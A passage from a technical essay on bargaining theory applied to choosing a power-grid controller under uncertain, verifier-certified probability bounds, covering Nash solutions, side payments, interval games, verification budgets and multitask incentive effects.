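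Bossert and colleagues prove that rules of this type, the strictly monotone path solutions, are the only continuous rules that are efficient for maxmin parties. This gives the parties a reason to prefer the egalitarian rule or an unequal version of it. However, they have to fix the path in advance, which requires comparing requirements with each other, and the Nash rule avoids that comparison.

If the parties also give any positive Hurwicz weight to the best case, however, the same authors find that only dictatorial rules, which always favour one party, are both continuous and efficient.

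For example, suppose the operator's and households' gains total at most 0.10 under one model, while under the other the operator's gain plus twice the households' gain is at most 0.30. The egalitarian rule gives each party 0.05 under the first model and 0.10 under the second, which is worth 0.075 to a party that weights the two models equally. The parties could instead choose gains of 0.02 for the operator and 0.08 for the households under the first model, and 0.14 and 0.08 under the second, which is worth 0.08 to each. Such an exchange may exist whenever the rate at which one party's gain trades for the other's differs between models. Under a dictatorial rule, no exchange can benefit everyone, because the dictator already has the largest possible gain under every model.

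Peters and Bossert (2001), in *Minimax Regret and Efficient Bargaining Under Uncertainty*, asked the same question about parties who want to minimise their largest regret. For two bargainers, the efficient rules again follow monotone paths, but each path starts at the utopia point, where both parties get their largest possible gains, and descends to the frontier. The equal-loss rule in the table is the simplest example.

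With more than two bargainers, Peters and Bossert find that only dictatorial rules are efficient. Equal losses, for instance, can leave a party below its fallback. Suppose three parties could gain at most 0.20, 0.20 and 0.02, and the fractions of these maximums that they receive must sum to 1. Equal losses would be 0.033 each, which puts the third party 0.013 below its fallback. Peters and Bossert do find acceptable rules for any number of parties when they build scale covariance into the regret preferences, so that a party's units no longer matter. On the dial, for example, if regret is measured as a fraction of a party's largest gain, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives both parties a regret of 50% under either model, and no plan gives both less.

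These theorems concern parties who can wait to learn which model is correct before they set the dial. If they must set it now, the operator's worst case is 0.1(1 − x) and the households' is 0.1x, so no setting gives both more than 0.05. Applying the Nash rule to these worst cases gives x = 1/2, which is efficient. The theorems are not an objection to the Nash rule when one policy must be used under every model. They matter more to a group that expects to replace its controller as evidence arrives and wants to agree in advance on how it will choose.

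### Agreeing now or later

The table also shows what economists call a timing effect, in which the same rule can give different results before and after the parties learn which model is correct. If they wait until they know and then apply the Nash rule, each gains 0.075 on average. If they apply it now to their average gains, it selects the plan in the last row, which gives each 0.10 on average.

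The early agreement is better on average because it gives each party everything under the model where its gains take the least from the other. It is also harder to keep, because once the parties know that model 1 is correct, the households gain nothing from it and will want to renegotiate. The parties can't make this agreement at all if they have to choose one setting for both models.

Timing also matters when the parties know the policies' scores but not their own fallbacks. For this case, economists have proposed disagreement point concavity, a condition that every party should be at least as happy to settle now, using the expected disagreement point, as to wait until the uncertainty is resolved. *Nash solution and uncertain disagreement points* (Chun and Thomson, 1990) is one of several works on such conditions.

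The Nash rule can fail this condition on the grid. Suppose the operator's fallback is either 0.76 or 0.86, with equal probability, and the households' fallback is 0.80. With the three controllers' true scores, the rule picks B if the operator's fallback is 0.76 and A if it is 0.86. If the parties wait to learn the fallback, their average satisfaction probabilities are 0.94 for the operator and 0.925 for the households. If they settle now using the expected fallback of 0.81, the rule picks B, which gives the operator 0.92 and the households 0.95. The operator will therefore want to measure the old system's performance before signing, while the households will want to sign first.

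This conflict arises because the choice jumps from one controller to another. On the earlier dial, where the two satisfaction probabilities always summed to 1.8, the Nash rule would protect the households with probability 0.895 on average, whether the parties settled before or after the measurement. Chun (2021), in *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems*, uses axioms about uncertain fallbacks to characterise a family of "linear" solutions for two people, which includes both the egalitarian and the Nash solutions. These axioms alone therefore do not settle which of the two to use.

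Maxmin preferences narrow the choice further. In *Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points*, Bossert and Peters (1999) let the disagreement point vary while the feasible set stays fixed. Each party judges a rule by its lowest gain over the possible disagreement points. A rule is efficient for these parties exactly when it is Pareto optimal and a change of disagreement point never raises one party's gain while lowering another's. The proof again uses small shifts between the two cases, which would raise every party's lowest gain if one party's gain rose while another's fell.

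The efficient rules again follow monotone paths, now starting from whichever disagreement point turns out to be the true one. Efficient rules can still leave a party below its fallback. Bossert and Peters include a path on which the second party always gains one unit less than the first, so it ends up below its fallback when there is little to share. They exclude such paths by adding an axiom that makes the outcome depend only on the gains that leave nobody below their fallback. The same path must then apply to every feasible set.

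Bossert and Peters show that no efficient rule exists if the parties look only at their best cases. Their proof needs no uncertainty about d. In the same problem, one can pick one outcome that gives party 1 slightly less and everybody else slightly more, and another that does the same to party 2. Across the two outcomes, everyone's best case is higher than under the rule. Optimistic parties therefore have a poor basis for choosing a rule, since each would accept a bad outcome in one case in return for a good one in another.

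All of these small shifts depend on the shape of the feasible set. Bossert and Peters assume that it is convex and that a party can always give up a little so that everyone else gains a little. A feasible set of three separate controllers satisfies neither assumption, and allowing lotteries over them only makes it convex. Without these assumptions, a monotone path may also contain none of the available policies, so the parties would need another rule for choosing one near the path.

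### When the parties can make payments

Conflicts over one indivisible policy are easier to settle if the parties can compensate each other. In *Risk-Averse Bargaining in a Stochastic Optimization Context*, Gutjahr, Kovacevic and Wozabal study a group that runs a joint project with an uncertain profit and decides in advance how to divide it. Their detailed example is the owners of an apartment building who install solar panels on its roof.

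A coherent acceptability functional represents each party's attitude to risk. It assigns a monetary value to an uncertain payoff and meets four conditions.

- A payoff that is never lower than another has at least as high a value.
- Multiplying a payoff by a positive number multiplies its value by the same number.
- The value of two payoffs together is at least the sum of their separate values.
- Adding a certain amount of money to a payoff adds that amount to its value.

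Under a mild technical assumption, the value of a payoff is then its lowest expected amount over some convex set of probability distributions. This closely resembles a certified lower bound that takes the worst case over several world models. Suppose a stakeholder receives £100 million when its requirement holds and nothing otherwise, and its set consists of those models and their mixtures. A policy is then worth £100 million times L to this stakeholder.

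The functional can also express caution when the probabilities are known. Average Value-at-Risk, the most widely used example, averages the worst share α of outcomes. For a requirement that holds with probability p, this gives 1 − (1 − p)/α, or 0 if that is negative. With α = 2/3, it counts every failure one and a half times. A verifier that overstates the failure probability by half would report the same number, but Gutjahr and colleagues also apply each party's functional to its fallback, so the caution affects the values of both the agreement and the fallback.

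The division must satisfy three axioms. It must be Pareto optimal, treat parties in identical positions equally, and be strategy-proof. Strategy-proof here means that if a party splits into several equal parts, each with an equal part of its fallback, the parts together get what the whole party would have got, and nobody else's result changes.

Exactly one solution satisfies these axioms. Let vᵢ be the value of party i's fallback, which must be positive, and let z be the largest total value that the group can achieve. Party i then receives

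uᵢ = z × vᵢ / (sum of all the parties' v).

The same solution maximises the product of the gains uᵢ − vᵢ, each raised to the power vᵢ, so each party's bargaining power is the value of its fallback, vᵢ.

Suppose a project is worth £12 million and two parties have fallbacks of £4 million and £2 million. The proportional solution gives them £8 million and £4 million. The ordinary Nash solution divides the £6 million surplus equally, for totals of £7 million and £5 million. If the first party splits into two companies with fallbacks of £2 million each, the Nash solution gives each of the three companies £4 million, so the first party's owners gain £1 million by splitting. Under the proportional solution, they still get £8 million.

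This argument does not carry over to satisfaction probabilities. If the household body splits into a northern and a southern group, each group's requirement is at least as likely to hold as the original, so a fallback of 0.80 doesn't become two fallbacks of 0.40. Dividing in proportion to fallbacks makes sense when a fallback measures how much someone has put into a project. It is hard to see why stakeholders should get more influence because the existing arrangements serve them well.

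Payments can, however, resolve the earlier disagreement about policies Q and R. Q scored (0.9, 0.5) under one model and (0.5, 0.9) under the other, and R scored (0.6, 0.6) under both, so two maxmin stakeholders preferred R. Suppose each requirement is worth £100 million to its stakeholder when it holds, and each stakeholder promises to pay the other stakeholder half of that amount if it does. Each then expects £70 million from Q under either model and £60 million from R, so both prefer Q.

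For this reason, Gutjahr and colleagues conclude that the parties have no conflict of interest about how to run the project. They should choose whatever maximises the total value and then divide it. Cautious parties have a reason to cooperate that risk-neutral ones lack, because they can reduce their risks by pooling them. They have to sign the agreement before they know the outcome, because afterwards one of them will regret having agreed to share.

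The method requires some agreement about probabilities. In the earlier climate policy example, a French government put the probability of severe warming between 10% and 30%, and a British one put it between 40% and 60%. Suppose the British government wins £65 million from the French if severe warming occurs and pays them £35 million if it doesn't. Each government's lowest expected profit is £5 million. Doubling the bet would double that profit, so both would want to keep raising the bet, and the total value for them to divide has no maximum. Gutjahr and colleagues avoid this by requiring at least one probability distribution that belongs to every party's set.

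### Why payments do not correct a loose proof

Pooling helped with Q because one requirement did better whenever the other did worse. If the two bounds of 0.5 are low only because the proofs are loose, the parties have no second model to hedge against, and the payments raise neither party's certified payoff. Even if the true probabilities are both 0.9, adding the bounds proves only a total of 1.0, or £50 million each.

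Bounds that are loose for this reason can also violate the first of the four conditions. If controller B protects the households in every run in which C does, and in some others, then any coherent functional must assign B at least as high a value as C. But the verifier certified 0.81 for B and 0.87 for C, so in that case the two bounds cannot both be worst-case probabilities over the same set of distributions.

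If the parties use the bounds anyway, the error affects both the choice of policy and the payments. Suppose again that each requirement is worth £100 million when it holds, and that each fallback is worth £80 million. The certified totals are £177 million for A, £172 million for B and £176 million for C, so the parties choose A. The fallbacks are equal, so each party should receive half of A's total, £88.5 million. The operator's certified payoff from A is £95 million and the households' is £82 million, so the operator pays the households £6.5 million.

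On the true scores, the operator ends up with £89.5 million and the households with £96.5 million. If the parties had known those scores, they would have chosen B and received £93.5 million each. The looser bound therefore gains the households £3 million and costs the operator £4 million, a net loss of £1 million for the group. This loss is smaller than the loss from choosing C, because with payments the parties need only compare totals. But the method depends on money being an acceptable substitute for a reliable supply, and people who depend on electric medical equipment might not accept it as one.

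### Coalitions with uncertain savings

Gutjahr and colleagues assume that only the whole group can act. If smaller coalitions can also act, the problem becomes a coalitional game, which assigns each coalition the amount it could earn by itself. In an interval version, each amount is an interval. Suppose the operator, the households and the owner of a large battery can save the following amounts by coordinating.

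| Coalition | Saving in £ million a year |
|---|---|
| Any one party alone | 0 |
| Operator and households | [4, 6] |
| Operator and battery owner | [2, 4] |
| Households and battery owner | [0, 2] |
| All three | [9, 15] |

The Shapley value gives each party the average amount it adds to the group over every order in which the parties could join, here six. With the lower ends, the operator adds nothing in the two orders where it comes first, 4 and 2 in the two where it comes second, and 9 in each of the two where it comes last. The average is 24/6, or 4. The same calculation with the upper ends gives 36/6, or 6, so the operator's interval is [4, 6]. The households' interval is [3, 5] and the battery owner's is [2, 4].

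These intervals add up to [9, 15], the saving for all three. They are also in the core, meaning no smaller coalition could do better alone. For example, the operator and the households together get [7, 11], which is higher at both ends than the [4, 6] they could save without the battery.

The result is a set of intervals, but the parties will eventually have to divide an actual sum. If the saving turns out to be £12 million, halfway between £9 million and £15 million, they could each take the midpoint of their interval and receive £5 million, £4 million and £3 million. They would have to agree on this as a second rule, since many other divisions also stay within the three intervals.

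The calculation can also fail to produce intervals. Suppose the operator and the households could save [4, 10] by themselves, while all three together would save exactly 12 because the battery removes the uncertainty. The battery owner's share is then 3 using the lower ends and 1.67 using the upper ends, so the supposed lower end is above the upper one. Removing uncertainty is part of the battery's value, and separate calculations for the two ends do not capture it.

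The operator and the households can't divide satisfaction probabilities between them as they like. If a policy has scores of 0.96 and 0.90, they can move to (0.93, 0.93) only if some policy or lottery has those scores. The operator also can't run its preferred controller on part of a shared grid to show what it could achieve without the households. The interval Shapley value could still help divide the savings from a policy that the parties have already chosen.

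### Agreements that no party wants to leave

In a non-cooperative game, nobody can enforce an agreement, so an agreement holds only if each party prefers to keep it. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices where no party can gain by changing only its own choice. When payoffs are intervals, one first has to define what counts as a gain.

Deepan, Kumam and Chaipunya (2026), in *Stability of ideal Nash equilibrium points in generalized multi-criteria games, interval-valued games*, rank one interval at least as high as another if its lower and upper ends are each at least as high as the other's. In an ideal equilibrium, each party's current choice ranks at least as high as every alternative. They prove that the ideal equilibria are exactly the outcomes that are equilibria both when everyone receives their lower ends and when everyone receives their upper ends.

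This condition is demanding. If the household body could choose a controller by itself, it would have no ideal choice, because no controller's interval is highest at both ends. C has the highest lower end, at 0.87, B has the highest upper end, at 0.99, and A falls between them at both ends. The operator does have an ideal choice, A, whose frequency interval is highest at both ends.

Weaker definitions can accept almost every option. Zhang and Huang (2021), in *On Ekeland's variational principle for interval-valued functions with applications*, accept an option unless another is strictly better at both ends of the interval. All three controllers pass this test for the households. An accepted option need not be best at either end. If three options have losses of [1, 2], [0, 3] and [−1, 4], the second is acceptable, although the first has a smaller highest loss and the third has a smaller lowest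 loss.

Zhang and colleagues extended this approach to the order that compares intervals by centre and width. An option fails their weakest test only if another has both a better centre and a smaller width. An option with an exactly known score has zero width, the smallest possible, so it always passes, even if it is a controller that is certain to black out every vulnerable household. Their proof that approximate solutions always exist also relies on widths being non-negative, because if every option could be improved by some fixed amount, the widths would eventually become negative.

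Each party could instead consider only its lower bounds. This produces an ordinary game, which has an equilibrium if there are finitely many choices and the parties can choose at random. But the equilibrium depends on the slack in the bounds.

Ideal equilibrium is most useful for checking whether the parties would keep an agreement. Suppose the operator and the household body each name a controller. If they name the same one, the region adopts it. Otherwise the existing arrangements continue, and their satisfaction probabilities are known to be 0.80. If both name A, neither gains by naming something else, because A's lower bounds, 0.95 and 0.82, are both above 0.80. The same is true of B and C. All three agreements are therefore ideal equilibria, even though C is worse for both parties than A or B. The intervals establish that the parties would consent to any of the three controllers, but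 do not help the parties choose among them.

A loose bound can hide an agreement that the parties would in fact keep. If the household interval for A were [0.79, 0.95] instead of [0.82, 0.95], naming A would no longer be an ideal equilibrium, even though A's true probability is 0.90.

The opposite mistake is also possible when the fallback is uncertain. Suppose the households' fallback lies in [0.75, 0.85] and their interval for A is [0.82, 0.95]. Both endpoints are higher for A, but the true probabilities could be 0.85 for the fallback and 0.82 for A, in which case the households would be better off leaving. So an ideal equilibrium, despite its demanding definition, need not be an equilibrium of the game with the true payoffs.

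This second problem disappears as the verifier tightens its bounds. Deepan and colleagues show that when payoffs converge uniformly, any limit of ideal equilibria is an ideal equilibrium of the limiting game. If every interval shrinks to the true satisfaction probability, the limiting equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of the true game. The limiting game may also have equilibria that are not limits of ideal equilibria. The result gives no guarantee about the bounds the parties have at any particular time.

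### Giving each end of the interval a representative

The theories above do not include a bargaining solution that takes an interval for each party and returns one indivisible policy. But Deepan and colleagues treat an interval as a pair of numbers, which suggests a way to build such a solution from Nash's. Each party sends two representatives, one who cares only about the lower end of the party's gain and one only about the upper end. The Nash solution for the four representatives is the policy that maximizes the product of their gains.

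On the grid, with the intervals from the previous section and fallbacks of 0.80, this product is 76.5 millionths for A, 27.2 millionths for B and 62.4 millionths for C, so the parties would choose A. The units in which a party measures its utility still don't matter as long as all four gains are positive, and a policy with a lower bound below any party's fallback is ruled out.

Choosing the number of representatives means choosing how cautious the procedure is. If each party's cautious representative has clout 1 − w and its hopeful one has clout w, the procedure becomes the Hurwicz criterion applied to the logarithm of the Nash product. As before, it selects C when w is below about 0.44 and never selects B.

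## Directing verification effort and who gains from it

The certified intervals for the grid are too wide to show that controller B is the Nash solution. The parties could pay for more verification, but they would have to decide what to verify, when to stop and who should pay. (The calculations for the grid, the dial and the simulated winters below are hypothetical, and their arithmetic does not come from a published source.)

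### Narrowing the intervals until the choice is clear

Suppose the verifier finds every score to within 0.01. The Nash product then lies between 0.0135 and 0.0187 for A, between 0.0154 and 0.0208 for B, and between 0.0063 and 0.0099 for C. This rules out C, but the ranges for A and B still overlap. If the verifier finds every score to within 0.003, B's lowest possible product is 0.0172 and A's highest is 0.0168, so the parties can be sure that B has the highest product.

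With simulation, the extra precision requires many more trials. If the true probability is 0.90, a 95% margin of error of 0.01 takes about 3,500 trials, and a margin of 0.003 takes about 38,000, so it makes sense to narrow only the intervals that could change the choice.

*Robust Approximation and Incremental Elicitation in Voting Protocols* (Lu and Boutilier, 2011) describes a way to choose which voter to question next when each voter has revealed only part of a ranking. The program finds the candidate with the smallest maximum regret and the rival that could cause this regret. It then asks one voter the question whose answer could most reduce the gap between these two candidates, because an answer that leaves the gap unchanged can't lower the candidate's maximum regret. The program stops when the regret is zero or low enough to tolerate.

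On the grid, the equivalent of asking a question is telling the verifier to narrow one interval. The table starts with the intervals used for the interval rules, where only the household scores of A and B are uncertain by more than 0.01.

| What the verifier has narrowed | Largest regret of A, B and C | Current choice | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.0217, 0.0244, 0.0192 | C | A |
| A's household score, to within 0.01 | 0.0112, 0.0176, 0.0184 | A | B |
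| B's household score as well, to within 0.01 | 0.0073, 0.0033, 0.0145 | B | A |
| A's household score and B's frequency score, to within 0.003 | 0.0051, 0.0011, 0.0134 | B | A |
| All four scores of A and B, to within 0.003 | 0.0036, 0, 0.0125 | B | none |

Two orders are enough to move the choice from C to B, and the verifier never has to return to C. In the third row, B's regret is A's highest possible product minus B's lowest. Lowering the upper bound on A's household score by one point reduces this regret by 0.0017, because that score's gain is multiplied by the operator's large gain from A. Raising the lower bound on B's frequency score by one point reduces it by 0.0014, and tightening either of the other two bounds by one point reduces it by 0.0011. The verifier should therefore start with A's household score, unless household trials cost much more than frequency trials.

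Lu and Boutilier tested the method on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. It took an average of 11.8 pairwise comparisons per voter to prove which kind had won under the Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking. Random questions took 20.6, and efficiently eliciting complete rankings would have taken 25. On 3,662 ballots from an Irish election, the method took 18.6 comparisons, against 31.2 for random questions. After 5.8 comparisons per voter, the maximum regret had fallen to 18% of its starting value.

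We can't assume that a verifier would save as much, because a proof attempt may run for a week without improving any bound, whereas a voter's answer settles a comparison. Lu and Boutilier also found smaller savings when the rankings they generated were closer to random. They cite theoretical results showing that, in the worst case, most voting rules need nearly complete rankings to determine a winner.

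### Searching along the frontier

So far the verifier has worked on a fixed list of policies. If engineers can still design new ones, they can search the efficient frontier directly and track how far they might be from it. The frontier generally has infinitely many points, as *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008) notes, so the usual aim is to approximate it.

In *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking*, Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker (2012) enclose the Pareto frontier between an inner and an outer boundary.

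1. Choose a weight for each requirement and compute the policy with the largest weighted sum of satisfaction probabilities.
2. Add its pair of scores to the inner set. Lotteries over the policies found so far are achievable too, so the inner set also contains the line segments between their scores.
3. Draw the line of points with the same weighted sum. No policy lies beyond it, so the line becomes part of the outer boundary.
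4. Find where the outer boundary is furthest from the inner set, choose new weights that point towards this gap, and repeat until the gap is small enough.

In their example, putting all the weight on one requirement and then on the other gives the scores (0.4, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.9). The outer boundary still allows (0.4, 0.9). Searching with equal weights then shows that no policy's scores add up to more than 1, which is the sum for both policies already found. The frontier is therefore the line segment between those two points, and the search ends.

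If engineers could search over the grid's three controllers and their lotteries in this way, they would find A and then B. The best product so far would be 0.0180, from B, but the outer boundary would still allow (0.96, 0.95), with a product of 0.0240. A third search, with weights in the ratio 5 to 4, would show that nothing lies beyond the segment from A to B. No point on or below that line has a product above 0.0180, so B is the Nash solution. The searches would never find C, because no positive weights make it the best.

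ARIA suggested a search of this kind in its call for proposals, and the published results are encouraging. With two objectives, Forejt and colleagues needed 2 to 11 points to approximate each frontier to within 0.0001. Adding a third objective to one family of models raised the number from 6 or 7 to about 60. A scheduling model with 2.5 million states took about an hour and a half.

Their computation stops when successive values hardly change, which does not guarantee that the values are close to the true ones. *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs* (2024) gives a version that uses guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the best weighted sum at each step and continues until the gap between them is below a chosen size. Slack in the bounds then can't favour one requirement by more than this gap allows.

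The method requires a model small enough to compute with, but the loosest bounds tend to come from larger models. For those, D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, generate policies at random and simulate each one. The pessimistic corners of the resulting confidence intervals give an inner boundary that is valid with a chosen probability. However, they show that no finite amount of sampling can give a valid outer boundary, because an unsampled policy may be better. Parties who rely on sampling therefore get a lower bound on what they can achieve, but can't tell how much better they could do.

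If the parties check a 95% interval after every batch of trials until the answer is clear, they have many chances to be misled. D'Argenio and colleagues address this problem by dividing the permitted error among an unlimited number of batches of policies, for example 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and so on, so the total never exceeds 5%. The parties could divide the error among repeated checks of the same policies in the same way. Each later check would then need a wider interval for the same number of trials, so checking too often is wasteful.

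### Certifying the difference between two policies

The parties don't need to know exactly how good A and B are if they can establish which is better. Bounding each one separately can be a poor way to do this. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) gives the example of the functions 2.1x and 2x, where x lies between −1 and 1. Their separate ranges are [−2.1, 2.1] and [−2, 2], so subtracting one range from the other gives [−4.1, 4.1]. But both functions receive the same x, so the difference is 0.1x, which lies in [−0.1, 0.1].

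*ReluDiff* applies this idea to two neural networks with the same structure and slightly different weights, such as a network and its compressed version. It pairs each unit in one network with its counterpart in the other and propagates bounds on their difference through the layers. If the final bound is too loose, the program splits the range of the input that most affects the difference and tries again. Paulsen and colleagues tried to prove with several tools that a network gives the same output as an identical copy. *ReluDiff* proved it in under a second, but one established tool ran for hours without success, and another could not have proved it however long it ran. Across 842 properties, *ReluDiff* proved 745, and no other tool proved more than 413.

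These proofs concern a network's output for each input, whereas the parties need the difference between two probabilities. Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs*, compute such differences for Markov decision processes. They assign a reward of 1 to reaching one target and −1 to reaching another, so the expected total reward is the difference between the probabilities of reaching them. Standard methods can find the lowest and highest values of this difference, in many cases in polynomial time.

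A joint calculation does not always give a tighter bound. An example from Gerlach and colleagues makes a nearly fair coin from biased bits. It draws two bits, returns the first if they differ, and otherwise tries again. Suppose each bit is 0 with a probability that can vary between 0.59 and 0.61. Each result then has a probability between 0.479 and 0.521, so subtracting the ranges bounds the difference at 0.042. The joint calculation also gives 0.042, because the conditions that most favour one result are the worst for the other.

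For two controllers, the benefit comes from the conditions they share. If the model lets the unknown demand depend on which controller is running, B's worst case can coincide with A's best, and the joint bound is no tighter than subtraction. Requiring the unknown probabilities to be the same for both controllers can make the bound much harder to compute. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that comparing two policies is, in general, as hard as deciding whether statements about polynomials hold for all real numbers. The proof links unknown probabilities in different parts of the model, as in the earlier example where the same chance of wind applied on two days.

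In simulation, engineers can run both controllers through the same winters. Suppose that in 1,000 winters A fails the households 100 times and B fails them 50 times, and that A also fails in each of those 50 winters. The separate 95% margins are about 0.019 for A and 0.014 for B, so subtracting one interval from the other gives a difference of 0.05 with a margin of 0.032. Comparing the controllers winter by winter reduces the margin to 0.014. If A and B never failed in the same winter, the winter-by-winter margin would be 0.024, about the same as for two independent sets of trials.

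How far a known difference settles the choice depends on the bargaining rule. Take the earlier case in which B always scores 0.04 below A on frequency and 0.05 above A on household supply. Then B's total is 0.01 higher, so the utilitarian rule prefers B to A, whatever the scores themselves are. For the Nash product, the scores still matter. If A's gains are g₁ for the operator and g₂ for the households, B's product minus A's is

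(g₁ − 0.04)(g₂ + 0.05) − g₁g₂ = 0.05g₁ − 0.04g₂ − 0.002.

A's frequency score is at least 0.95, so g₁ is at least 0.15. B is therefore better than A if A's household score is below 0.9375. B is also better than C if A's household score is above 0.84, because B's product is then higher than C's highest possible product. To settle on B, the verifier only has to narrow A's household interval from [0.82, 0.95] to one that lies between 0.84 and 0.9375. This is far easier than finding four scores to within 0.003, provided that A and B are similar enough for the engineers to prove the differences.

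### A pass mark and best estimates

The parties could instead use the certificates only to exclude policies, then bargain over their best estimates of the remaining policies' scores. With a pass mark of 0.80 for both requirements, all three controllers pass, since their lowest certified bound is 0.81. If the estimates are accurate, the Nash rule then selects B.

Suppose each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The parties would then choose B about 77% of the time and A nearly all the rest. The average loss in the Nash product would be about 0.0005, compared with 0.0100 from choosing C. The chosen policy's estimates would still tend to be too high because of the optimizer's curse, but each party would have proof that the policy is better for it than its fallback.

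That proof is a good reason to set the pass mark at the fallback. The parties know they can all accept any policy that passes, so they need the estimates only to decide how to share the gains.

A higher pass mark can bring back the problem it was meant to avoid. If the mark for the household requirement is 0.85, A and B fail with bounds of 0.82 and 0.81. Only C passes, with 0.87, so accurate estimates can no longer help. The parties may still want such a mark if they care about the guarantee itself, for instance when the bounds are low because of real uncertainty about the world model. But if the bounds are low only because of the proof method, the mark lowers the true probability of meeting the household requirement from 0.95 to 0.88.

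Pass marks are also easy to manipulate once the bounds are known. The operator, which prefers A to B, could propose a household mark of 0.815. This would exclude B but leave A and C, and the Nash rule would then pick A. The mark would look like a concession to the households but would lower their true satisfaction probability from 0.95 to 0.90. The parties should therefore agree on the marks before the verifier reports any bounds.

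*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proposes a related procedure for a single decision maker. Among the policies with the best worst case, it chooses one that also does well under less adverse conditions. On the grid, C alone has the highest worst-case product, so the procedure would pick C without considering how well A and B are likely to perform. A pass mark lets estimates of likely performance decide among more policies, because every policy above the mark is acceptable.

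Each party has a reason to argue for estimates that favour its preferred policy, and a verifier cannot refute an estimate inside the certified interval. Estimates are therefore most suitable when a trusted third party can run the trials, or when the parties agree on the estimation method before seeing its results.

### Who wants better verification

These methods assume that the stakeholders want tighter bounds, which isn't always true. In the dial example from the section on slack, if the disagreement point is fixed, a constant slack of s in the household bound leads the Nash rule to give the households s/2 more than it would on the true scores. With a slack of 0.10, they get 0.95 and the operator gets 0.85. Removing the slack would lower the households' probability to 0.90, so the household body would have a reason to refuse even if it were free, and the operator would have a reason to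 pay for verifying the households' requirement.

The household body could keep the slack without dishonesty by wording its requirement broadly, declining to share data about household demand, or not funding a better proof.

The operator could do the same. If the slacks are s₁ for the operator and s₂ for the households, the households' true gain is 0.10 + (s₂ − s₁)/2, so equal slacks leave it at 0.10. But the certified gains sum to 0.20 − s₁ − s₂, so no certified agreement is possible once the slacks add up to 0.20. Each party's slack works like a claim on the available gain. Each does better by claiming more as long as the other does not, but if both claim too much, they keep the existing arrangements.

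This strategy is also risky because other kinds of slack either don't help the households or hurt them. A stakeholder who knows only that its requirement is hard to verify can't tell whether it will benefit.

Policy-dependent slack gives both parties a reason to want better verification. When loose household bounds lead the parties to choose C instead of B, the probability that the households' requirement holds is 0.88 instead of 0.95, and the probability for the operator's requirement is 0.90 instead of 0.92. If each requirement is worth £100 million to its stakeholder when it holds, removing the slack is worth £7 million to the households and £2 million to the operator.

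The operator and the households may still disagree about which policy to verify first. A moderately tighter household bound for either A or B would be enough to stop the Nash rule from choosing C. Tightening only A's bound makes the rule choose A, which gives the operator 0.96 and the households 0.90. Tightening only B's bound makes it choose B, which gives the operator 0.92 and the households 0.95. The operator would therefore rather pay for a proof about A, and the households for one about B.

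Competition between the parties could produce a good result. If each pays until the household slack for its favourite is 0.01, the certified products are 0.0135 for A and 0.0154 for B, so they choose B. But a household body with less money than the operator might have to stop earlier, in which case they would choose A. Even the neutral, regret-guided method has this problem, since it starts with A's household score and the parties choose A if the budget runs out after that first check.

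### Requirements that a verifier can measure

The developer who designs the policies also responds to whatever the verifier can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, developed the standard economic model of this problem, in which an employer (the "principal") wants a worker (the "agent") to perform several tasks but can measure some of them better than others. Their example is paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics argue that teachers would then spend more time on the basic skills that the tests cover and less on curiosity and creative thinking.

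Suppose the employer can measure only task 1. The best rate of pay per unit of measured performance is then proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂.

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on tasks 1 and 2. C₁₂ is how fast the marginal cost of effort on task 2 rises with effort on task 1, and C₂₂ is how fast it rises with effort on task 2. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, C₁₂ is positive, so the employer should pay less for task 1 than if it were the only task. If they compete one for one and the unmeasured task is equally valuable at the margin, the best pay rate for task 1 is zero.

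Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a case of this in which a homeowner hires a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not whether the contractor is careful, and careless work is worth nothing. The contractor is willing to do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and will divide it as the homeowner asks. Any bonus for finishing on time would make the contractor put all of that effort into speed. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

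If a developer's pay or its controller's chance of being adopted rises with the certified bounds, those bounds play the role of the test scores. The developer would then do best by working on the frequency requirement, where an improvement shows up in the bound, and by choosing controllers that are easy to analyse. It would put less effort into household supply if improvements there barely changed the bound. The model assumes random measurement errors, whereas slack always makes a score too low. However, Holmstrom and Milgrom note that a measure the agent can manipulate may call for the same incentives.

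The wording of requirements raises the same problem. The household body could narrow its requirement to, for example, no household losing supply for more than an hour in any of 50 standard simulated winters. The verifier could then give a tight bound, but the developer would have little reason to prepare for other kinds of winter or to warn residents before an outage. A stakeholder that narrows its requirement to get a better bound should expect performance to get worse on the parts it leaves out.

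Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that constraints can replace rewards when performance is hard to measure, which is another argument for a pass mark. Once a controller passes, the developer gains nothing from a higher bound and can work on things the verifier can't check. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest grouping tasks by how easy they are to measure and giving the groups to different workers. One team could work on the frequency proof and be paid by results, while another worked on household supply for a fixed fee, though this is harder if a single controller determines both.

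In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a reward for one task becomes more useful when the employer can measure the competing tasks better. Better verification of household supply would therefore make it safer to reward the developer for frequency stability, so the operator would benefit too and could reasonably share the cost of verification. The evidence for the theory comes mostly from business. For example, they cite research on electronics firms which found that the difficulty of measuring individual sales best predicted whether a firm employed its own sales force. This correlation fits their model but is weak evidence of how developers respond to formal proofs.

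### Bargaining over the verification budget

The parties could respond to these incentives by requiring a minimum amount of verification. They can't limit slack directly, because nobody knows p, but they can limit the width of the certified interval, which is at least as large as the slack. If the household interval must be no wider than 0.02, constant slack can give the households an advantage of at most 0.01 on the dial.

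The objection is that the parties would bargain over the limit and the budget needed to meet it. On the dial, the operator gains exactly what the households lose from each reduction in slack, so the household body would ask for a limit of 0.10 and the operator for one of 0.02. Mandating equal spending on each requirement doesn't avoid the dispute, because a household trial costs much more than a frequency trial.

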